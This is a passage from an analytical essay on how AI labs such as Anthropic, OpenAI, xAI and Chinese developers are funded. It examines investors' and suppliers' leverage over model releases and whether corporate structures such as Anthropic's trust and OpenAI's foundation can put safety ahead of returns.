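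Singapore has two state-owned investors, GIC and Temasek. GIC manages much of the government's foreign reserves and judges its results mainly over 20 years. Temasek began with stakes in national businesses such as Singapore Airlines and had a portfolio of S$434 billion (about $324 billion) in March 2025. The expected long-term returns from both help fund the government's annual budget.

GIC has had an unusually prominent role at Anthropic. It led the February 2026 round with the American investment firm Coatue. For the May round, Anthropic named four American firms as leads and GIC as one of six co-leads. GIC invested again even though the pre-money valuation was $900 billion, more than twice the valuation three months earlier. Temasek was a significant investor in Anthropic's May round and had also joined OpenAI's March round.

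Anthropic did not say how much either fund invested. GIC was a lead investor in February and MGX was one of several co-leads below it, so GIC probably had more say over the price and terms than any Gulf fund. Most terms of a share sale concern money, so that influence did not necessarily give GIC power over how Anthropic develops AI.

State control alone doesn't explain why Singapore's funds behave differently from the Gulf's. Lee Hsien Loong was prime minister when he became GIC's chairman in 2011. But Singapore is not known to have tied either fund's stakes to a chip licence or a large data centre at home, so the investments look more like those of a big pension fund.

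The main differences from SoftBank are the relative size of the investment and the debt. SoftBank's OpenAI stake made up more than a fifth of the assets on its balance sheet in June. A hypothetical $3 billion Temasek stake in a lab would be less than 1% of its portfolio, and Temasek could lose all of it without having to sell other assets quickly.

### Korean and Japanese suppliers

South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix joined Anthropic's May round as "strategic infrastructure partners", along with the American company Micron. All three make memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities. Anthropic did not disclose their stakes. SK Telecom, a sister company of SK hynix, had invested $100 million in Anthropic in August 2023.

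These memory makers resemble Nvidia as investors, but less of the money they invest comes directly back to them as sales to the lab, because they sell much of their output to the firms that build AI processors and servers. A memory shortage would still give them some influence, because Anthropic's suppliers can't deliver more computing power without memory.

Japan's other known stakes seem small compared with SoftBank's. NTTVC, a venture firm funded by the telecoms company NTT, was among the significant investors in the same Anthropic round.

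### How China's labs are funded

SoftBank also has money in Chinese AI. One of its Vision Funds owns shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained ¥358 billion ($2.2 billion) on them in April–June 2026. ByteDance develops the Doubao models and pays for them mostly out of its existing business, as Alibaba does for Qwen and Tencent for Hunyuan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, initially funded it in a similar way, on a smaller scale, from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it became famous without outside investors.

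The independent startups rely on those same technology groups. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, for around $800 million in the year to March 2024. The Financial Times reported that part of the payment was credit for Alibaba's cloud services. Moonshot raised another $500 million at the end of 2025, at a reported valuation of $4.3 billion, and told staff it was in no hurry to list its shares.

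The state's role is clearer at Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Funds owned by the city of Hangzhou led an investment of more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in March 2025, and state-owned investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu followed. Local governments generally hope these investments will bring jobs and companies to their cities. The central government also set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in early 2025. That fund has to cover the whole industry, but it is smaller than one of SoftBank's instalments to OpenAI.

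Zhipu and another startup, MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Each raised around $600 million, and their combined total was about the size of Discovery Loop's seed round. A Hong Kong listing also brings in foreign money. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another of the emirate's state funds, bought shares in MiniMax's offering.

American investors are largely absent from Chinese AI companies, mainly because the US government restricts such investments. Some had begun to leave earlier, including Sequoia, which announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese business, now called HongShan.

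Chips may limit these labs more than money does. Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, so some rented them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

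The rule is too new to have clearly affected fundraising. A lab that releases half as often has to pay its staff for twice as long between new products, and its customers have more time to move to a competitor. Private investors would probably offer less for such a company. State funds might offer more, since the rule strengthens Beijing's argument for Chinese chips and for labs that can use them. If so, Moonshot and its peers would depend more on the state.

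### What pressure each kind of investor is likely to apply

SoftBank has the strongest reason to want OpenAI to move quickly. Its loans fall due on fixed dates, and it needs OpenAI's valuation to hold up until then. A safety delay that set OpenAI's growth back a year might be good for the company in the long run and still cause SoftBank serious trouble. An accident would also hurt SoftBank badly, since a 25% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it more than $27 billion even at the March price. But a heavily indebted investor has to worry first about losses that would come before its next repayment.

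SoftBank has less power to act on those interests than its stake suggests. It has already paid the $64.6 billion and can't sell much of its stake quickly without lowering the price of the rest. It can still offer OpenAI more money and data centres, but its lenders increasingly decide whether it can afford either.

GIC and Temasek invest over 20-year horizons and hold small stakes, so a delayed model or a postponed listing makes little difference to them, and a lab that wanted more time for testing would face less pressure from them. But neither fund is known to have made its investment depend on a safety policy. They may also leave decisions about safety to management because each lab is a small part of what they own.

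In China, whether labs face pressure to release models quickly or hold them back depends more on the government. Alibaba wants models that bring customers to its cloud, and local funds want companies that grow, so both have reasons to favour fast releases. But the authorities can hold a model back without owning shares in the lab, because public chatbots generally need to pass an official review before launch. That review focuses heavily on political content, so a lab could pass it and still release a model that is dangerous in other ways.

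## What power do investors gain over a lab?

SoftBank wants OpenAI to grow quickly and GIC can wait, but an investor's preferences matter only if it can act on them. Investors get some powers by contract when they buy shares, and others because the lab needs something they control, usually money or chips. Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filings show both kinds in unusual detail, because a company that lists in the United States has to file its main contracts.

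### Rights that come with the shares

Voting is investors' strongest formal right. Shareholders elect directors and approve the largest changes, such as a merger or a new charter. They don't vote on products, so a majority that disliked a delayed release would have to replace the directors who supported it, which could take months.

A board seat gives an investor more influence over whether a lab releases a model, because the board can tell the chief executive to release it or hold it back. An investor that leads a funding round can often appoint a director, but that director has only one vote and owes a duty to the company, not the investor. This duty is hard to enforce because a director who wants a faster release can usually argue that it would also be good for the company.

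Protective provisions let investors veto certain decisions, typically issuing shares that rank ahead of existing ones, selling the company, changing its charter or borrowing above a limit. The holders of a class of preferred shares usually decide by majority, so an investor with a tenth of the class can't block a decision alone. Standard venture contracts don't give investors a veto over product releases, though investors could refuse to approve a new loan until the company gave way on something else. Investors normally lose these vetoes when the company lists its shares.

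Observers attend board meetings and may speak but cannot vote, and the board can usually ask them to leave when it discusses a conflict of interest or legal advice. Information rights are weaker still, and normally cover accounts, budgets and perhaps inspection of the company's records. Neither lets an investor stop or force a release, but an investor with either can learn early that a model is late, while there is still time to apply pressure in other ways.

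### Pressure without a formal right

An investor can refuse to join the next round without giving a reason. A refusal matters more when the lab has less cash. OpenAI still depends on new money, so it has good reason to avoid bad news just before a round. Anthropic is much less exposed, because it had used up little of what it raised even before it went public.

Withholding a tranche is harder, because an investor that has signed a contract can refuse to pay only if the lab has missed a condition. A tranche that depends only on the date gives the investor no leverage over the lab's decisions. If the tranche depends on revenue, a lab that withdraws a popular model may lose the money even if the investor never mentions the model.

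A supplier can affect a lab faster than a lost vote would, by delivering chips late, giving other customers priority or charging more when a contract ends.

Investors can also talk to journalists. A leak about a late model or an unhappy backer can make it harder for a lab to hire people and sell shares. But investors usually have to keep what they learn confidential, and bad publicity lowers the value of their own stake. Founders may also be reluctant to take money from a venture firm that has criticised another founder in public.

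Control of the board is the only one of these powers that lets an investor decide whether to release a model. The others give the people who make that decision more to lose from a delay.

### Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's two largest known outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, have almost no formal power. They hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public but generally no vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The final prospectus put their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%, respectively.

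Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion in total.

If either company sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which carry a vote. The buyer still could not take control, because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and an independent trust elects most of the board. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the special share was meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

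Investors' lack of votes also makes their ties to a lab harder to trace. Companies have to list their main shareholders and their dealings with related parties, but the rules define both groups by voting securities. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's dealings with Amazon and Google therefore fall outside the parts of the prospectus meant to disclose such ties. Readers have to piece these dealings together from the risk warnings and contracts.

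### What the 12% cap measures

Press reports also say that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Amazon could still own 14.6%, because the cap limits how many of its convertible notes it can convert at any one time. These notes are loans Amazon made to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that they convert into Class N shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 per share, depending on the year.

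The share counts in the final prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, sets out, show that the 12% cannot refer to shares already issued:

| | Shares |
|---|---|
| Amazon's holding before it converted any notes at the listing | 1,644 million |
| Notes converted at the listing | 293 million |
| Amazon's holding afterwards | 1,936 million |
| Notes not yet converted | 1,548 million |
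| All Anthropic shares in issue afterwards | 13,220 million |
| All of those plus every share Anthropic could still have to issue | 18,138 million |

Amazon's 1,644 million shares were already 12.4% of the shares in issue before it converted notes into another 293 million. The 12% cap would have blocked that conversion if it counted only issued shares. For Amazon's final holding to fit under the cap, the total must be at least 16.1 billion shares, so the cap must also count many shares that Anthropic has promised but not issued, probably including staff options. Amazon owns 14.6% of the shares in issue, but no more than 12% when those promised shares are included.

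The cap doesn't protect Anthropic from Amazon, because Amazon can waive it. Amazon chose not to, perhaps to avoid the extra accounting duties and regulatory attention that can come with a larger stake. The unconverted notes can turn into shares at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap, and Anthropic repays in cash any that remain when they mature. If Amazon sold 100 million shares, it could probably convert notes into about as many new ones. Converting all the notes at once would give it 23.6% of the company, still without an ordinary vote.

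Google has a similar limit of 14.99%. If its purchase at the listing had taken it past a set threshold, it would have received a note instead of shares for the rest of its investment.

### Money that depends on milestones

In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, paying $10 billion immediately and making the other $30 billion depend on milestones (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Contracts filed in October show that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, but Anthropic redacted the targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

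This is the disclosed term most likely to affect a release. Suppose the targets require $20 billion of revenue in a quarter, and Anthropic expects $21 billion. If it withdraws a model that brings in $2 billion, it misses the target, and Google may keep its money. Google could pay anyway, but then Anthropic would depend on the goodwill of a company that sells a rival model.

Amazon's milestones depend on computing capacity, not revenue, and Anthropic withheld those figures too. Amazon invested $5 billion in the spring of 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more. At the end of July, $15 billion of that remained available, under an arrangement that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the November listing counts as that event, the offer lasts until May 2029. Anthropic could miss a capacity milestone if it decided to build up computing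 power more slowly, though a delayed model would not obviously cause it to miss one. Because they tie money to capacity, Amazon's terms resemble Nvidia's abandoned plan to pay OpenAI for each new gigawatt.

The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. It bought half of that at the listing, without waiting for those milestones. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this purchase counts dollar for dollar towards the commitment. Google's $10 billion purchase worked the same way, so the amount still available from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

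These purchases reduced the suppliers' leverage, since Anthropic now has $12.5 billion that it might otherwise have had to earn by meeting conditions. On the latest figures, Google, Amazon and AMD could still withhold a combined $27.5 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing, on top of the $146.6 billion it already had available. The conditional money is only about a tenth of that total, so Anthropic could afford to miss a target much more easily than in 2024.

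### Broadcom's notes

Anthropic will rent Google-designed AI chips from Broadcom, which helps make them, under a five-year lease. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, but it pays less rent at the time and owes Broadcom more.

The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent in notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during the contract's "Breach Period", and the same $1 billion would grow to $1.90 billion. Anthropic doesn't have to use the notes, and it has so much cash that it may have little reason to borrow at 9%.

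Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Broadcom's loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Broadcom is Anthropic's lessor, its potential lender and, since the listing, a shareholder. In another deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion for a special-purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says that the company is supporting the chips' resale value up to the amount of the senior loans, which means it bears some of the deal's risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose money in several ways at once.

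Another of Broadcom's terms, which may matter more than the interest, makes Anthropic's use of the expanded chip capacity depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Broadcom told investors this in an April filing, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. A long delay that hurt sales could therefore leave Anthropic with less computing power as well as less revenue. The term might be ordinary caution by a supplier that doesn't want to build chips for a customer who can't pay, but either way it gives Anthropic a reason to pursue growth.

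### What suppliers bought at the listing

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of Class N shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. Amazon was not one of them.

| Buyer | Paid | Shares bought | Business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | 120.5 million | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services to July 2033 |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | 120.5 million | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | AI chips |
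| Broadcom | $1 billion | 12.0 million | Lease of about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 12.0 million | At least $47.2 billion of cloud services to June 2033 |
| Micron | $1 billion | 12.0 million | Memory used in AI chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Part of TSMC, which manufactures AI chips |

The suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public and together got 2.4% of Anthropic. They aren't bound by the agreements that stop many early shareholders from selling for a period after a listing, although US securities law still restricts resales of privately sold shares. A supplier that disliked Anthropic's decisions could eventually sell, but that wouldn't put much pressure on the company, since even Micron's whole purchase is less than 0.1% of it.

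The share purchases probably matter more as a sign of commitment, since these companies now lose a little money if Anthropic does badly. For most of them, sales to Anthropic are far more important than the shares. Broadcom's $1 billion investment, for example, is less than 1% of the rent it expects from Anthropic.

### Microsoft at OpenAI, and investors at xAI

Microsoft has more contractual power at OpenAI than any single supplier seems to have at Anthropic. It received about 27% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025. The March 2026 funding round would have reduced that to about 23%, not counting whatever Microsoft bought in it. But OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board, so the stake does not let Microsoft choose directors. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board until it gave up the seat in July 2024.

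Microsoft's most important right is a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The licence stopped being exclusive when the companies revised their contract in April 2026. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft therefore earns less if OpenAI holds back a popular model, at least until the payments reach that total.

The licence could also make withdrawing a model less effective. If OpenAI stopped offering a model because it proved dangerous, Microsoft might still have the right to run it for its own customers, depending on terms the companies have not published in full. None of the disclosed contracts between Anthropic and its suppliers is known to grant such a right. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude through their clouds, but a right to resell a product is much narrower than a right to use the technology behind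 it.

Microsoft has also had some formal say over OpenAI's releases. By 2023 the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of either company's most capable models. It is unusual for an investor to have such a way to slow a release. It is unclear whether the arrangement survived the later contracts.

Much less is known about xAI. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI announced how much it had raised and from whom, but it did not publish investors' voting rights, vetoes or board seats. If its investors had the usual protective provisions, these did not stop Musk from merging the company into SpaceX about a month after the January 2026 round. A merger normally needs shareholders' approval, so the investors either agreed or had too few votes to block it, and many may have been glad to get SpaceX shares. Some also had informal access to Musk. For example, Antonio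 Gracias, founder of the investor Valor Equity Partners, was a director of SpaceX.

### Can a supplier without a vote still constrain a lab?

A supplier can gain power over a lab that has no other supplier to turn to. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs and those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google is developing Gemini, so neither would necessarily suffer if Anthropic fell behind.

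The cloud companies also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. Sales through their online marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The provider bills the customer, takes a fee and passes on the rest. It can also see Anthropic's prices and terms on its platform. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she led the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

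A supplier wouldn't necessarily use its control over computing power to hurry a release. Google and Amazon would still receive their guaranteed minimum payments during a delay, so they would lose mainly marketplace fees. Anthropic would bear most of the immediate cost, because it would be paying for capacity without earning anything from it. The size of those bills creates most of the pressure to release, even without a threat from Google. Cutting off computing power would help the supplier's own models by slowing Anthropic down, but it wouldn't get Claude to customers sooner.

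The usual reply is that several suppliers compete for Anthropic's business, which weakens each one's power over the company. This argument has considerable merit. Anthropic said in May that Claude was the first frontier model available on the three largest clouds. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, counts more than $750 billion of computing deals in the October filing, with more going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. If Amazon made unreasonable demands, Anthropic could move future work elsewhere.

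Some suppliers also need Anthropic badly. Cape Fear Advisors compared one year of each commitment with the supplier's total annual revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Losing Anthropic as a customer would badly hurt Broadcom. Amazon and Google could do without the sales, but their shares in Anthropic would lose some of their value if they seriously tried to deprive it of computing power. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend with it over a decade.

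Competition among suppliers protects a lab much better over several years than in an emergency. Anthropic called Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner in May, and a lab cannot quickly move a large training run to different chips. Spare capacity is also expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. Zinner notes that these contract rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a supplier could do so quietly by delivering a little late and blaming a shortage.

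The suppliers are also linked to one another. Google designs the chips that Anthropic will lease from Broadcom, so Anthropic depends on Google for much more than its $121.3 billion cloud contract. With the Broadcom lease, the total is about $246 billion, more than a quarter of all Anthropic's commitments. Broadcom is also developing custom chips for OpenAI, and TSMC manufactures Google's designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. TSMC makes Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips too. Anthropic could probably survive losing any one cloud provider, though the loss would do serious harm. It has no quick replacement for TSMC, whose $500 million purchase gave it less than 0.05% of the company.

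## Can a lab's legal structure put safety ahead of investors' returns?

A lab's charter can determine who chooses the directors, what they may consider, and who can sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual rules on all three. Elon Musk's AI business had one such rule but has dropped it. However, a charter cannot give a lab a second source of chips.

### What public benefit status changes

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

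Almost any realistic decision about releasing a model would pass that test. A board could justify holding a model back for six months of testing by citing the people it might harm, or justify releasing it on schedule by citing the customers it would help and the revenue that pays for safety research.

The law also limits who can sue. Directors owe the general public no duty to pursue the public purpose, so an outsider can't sue them for getting the balance wrong. Shareholders can, if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 2% of the company was worth more than $19 billion. Since the listing, anyone who owns about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million at the offer price, can sue, including a charity that thinks the company is moving too fast. The charity would still probably lose, because directors can meet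 the legal test so easily.

Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so directors of an ordinary company can usually delay a risky product on the grounds that an accident would cost shareholders more later. Public benefit status matters when directors can't show that a decision would eventually benefit shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling directors of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, because they had adopted a takeover defence to protect its community-minded culture without showing such a benefit. The status also matters when a company is for sale. Ordinary directors who sell control generally have to seek the best price, while directors of a public benefit corporation may prefer a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

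A Delaware public benefit corporation can drop that status fairly easily. Since 2020 the state's default rule has required only a board proposal and a simple majority of the votes, though a company's charter can require more. The law also requires little disclosure. The company must report to its shareholders every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but it doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside auditor.

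Public benefit status therefore protects directors who choose caution but does little to make them choose it. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it also wanted to give directors the "accountability and incentives" to strike the right balance when a decision's consequences would reach far beyond the company.

### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic now has five classes of shares, which its S-1 describes.

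| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
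| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's right to elect directors has grown in stages, from one of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), to four of seven now. It is a purpose trust, which means the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. That suits Anthropic's mission, but it also means no beneficiary has an obvious reason to sue trustees who neglect their job.

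Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Four of the five seats were filled at the time of the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Judging by their careers, he is right. The trustees have experience running institutions and advising governments, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

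The founders' share is much newer. Anthropic asked shareholders to approve it in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until then, its leaders had no extra votes. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own about 10% of the company, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Once they do, they will own about 2% of the company but still control 50.1% of the general vote, because issuing new shares doesn't dilute Class F.

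The general vote elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so outside shareholders have the most influence when the founders disagree. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Ordinary shareholders would then elect those three directors. But shareholders couldn't replace them quickly, because the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The trust would still choose the majority of the board, since the Class T share has no expiry date.

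### Who would win a dispute over a delayed release?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that customers badly want, but late tests suggest it could help someone make a biological weapon. Some people want to release it now with extra filters, while others want to hold it back for six months.

If the founders wanted the delay and outside shareholders didn't, the founders would win easily, because the shareholders couldn't replace any director while the founders voted together. The shareholders could sue, but a board that had studied the test results would have an excellent defence. Their best option would be to sell their shares. That could lower the share price, which would make Anthropic's pay less attractive and reduce what it raised from each new share, but the company has enough cash to wait.

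The trustees would find it much harder to impose a delay that the founders opposed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could advise the directors they had chosen and, if that failed, replace them. The new directors could then order the company to stop, or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, while the company could release the model in an afternoon. Even a late decision would have some value. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic and its partners control, so the company can withdraw a model after release.

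The trust's majority is also weaker than it looks. Zinner notes that filling one of its four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026 and the trustees hadn't replaced him by early October. That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in a three-three split over this release.

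A dispute like this might not even reach the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a release. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Executives decide unless the committee or the whole board steps in.

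The pre-listing charter gave the trust one useful right, to receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Selling access to a model that stays on Anthropic's servers probably doesn't count as a transfer.

Anthropic's employees have no vote on releases, but they may have the most practical power of anyone except the founders, because the company can't operate without them. Many joined because they worry about AI, and if they refused to work on a dangerous release, management would find it hard to ignore them. But they also own shares, and they could oppose a long delay because it would make those shares worth less.

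### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a much weaker check on the people running Anthropic than its board majority suggests.

The S-1's cover page doesn't show whether he is right, because it limits Class E shares to voting on "certain limited matters" without listing them. Popular AI describes these as votes on specified protections, which sounds more like a right to approve changes to the company's structure than to reverse a particular decision by the trustees.

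When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. But loops found nothing in the pre-listing version of Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. He inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

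The most likely reading is that founders and employees can jointly change the trust's powers, as shareholders used to be able to do. That would be an improvement for anyone worried about investors, because outsiders with large holdings could no longer change those powers. The founders couldn't change them alone either. But in the dispute above, if founders and employees both wanted to release the model, they could threaten to rewrite the trust, and the trustees would know that before they replaced anyone.

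### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to maximise its profits.

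The board used that control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. According to Fortune (2026), safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for his dismissal, but Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that found a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. In either case, the directors had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't stop the staff from leaving.

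In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. But a charity can't simply give up valuable assets, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge the deal. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. When the restructuring went through that October, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, the limits on investors' returns ended, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and a warrant for more if the company's value rises enough.

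Stokel-Walker still gives the Foundation's stake as 26%, but the March 2026 funding round would have reduced it to about 22% unless something protected it from dilution. A 22% stake would be worth roughly $275 billion at the autumn price. The Foundation has a separate right to appoint and remove every director of the company, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

The attorneys general attached conditions before they agreed not to oppose the deal. Under the most important one, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. This is much stricter than the balancing test it replaces for those decisions. It also has a better enforcer, since a state attorney general has more reason than a shareholder to object that a company was too careless.

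California's agreement with OpenAI also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to demand changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release after advice from an internal group, but the committee can overrule that decision. The published descriptions of Anthropic's structure don't mention any such direct power for its trust.

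But the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who hold power over the company, are less independent than Anthropic's trustees. Most of them also sit on the company's board, so it is hard to see how one board would discipline the other. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI and was appointed in September 2026, as the deadline approached. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

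The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. If a delayed model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $27 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's Class T share has no claim on profits, so the trust that holds it doesn't face that temptation.

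Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. The trial therefore left the structure in place without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had broken any promise by turning a charity's research into a trillion-dollar business. Musk said he would appeal.

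### xAI and Musk's votes

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had dropped that status by May 2024, when his first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own public purpose was still before a court. xAI didn't announce the change, and the press noticed only in 2025. Since customers and commentators missed it for about a year, the status was probably a weak safeguard.

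xAI now belongs to SpaceX, an ordinary corporation with no public purpose in the legal sense. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each. If every other share has one vote, the owner of ten-vote shares needs only a little over 9% of the company to outvote everybody else, and Musk owns far more than that. SpaceX's investors can't force xAI to hurry a model. They can't force it to delay one either, and no trust, foundation or committee is publicly known to have that power.

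Musk could choose to put safety first at xAI, and nobody except perhaps a court could stop him. In that narrow sense, xAI has as much protection from investors as Anthropic does, but it has no protection from Musk himself.

### Do these structures bend when money is at stake?

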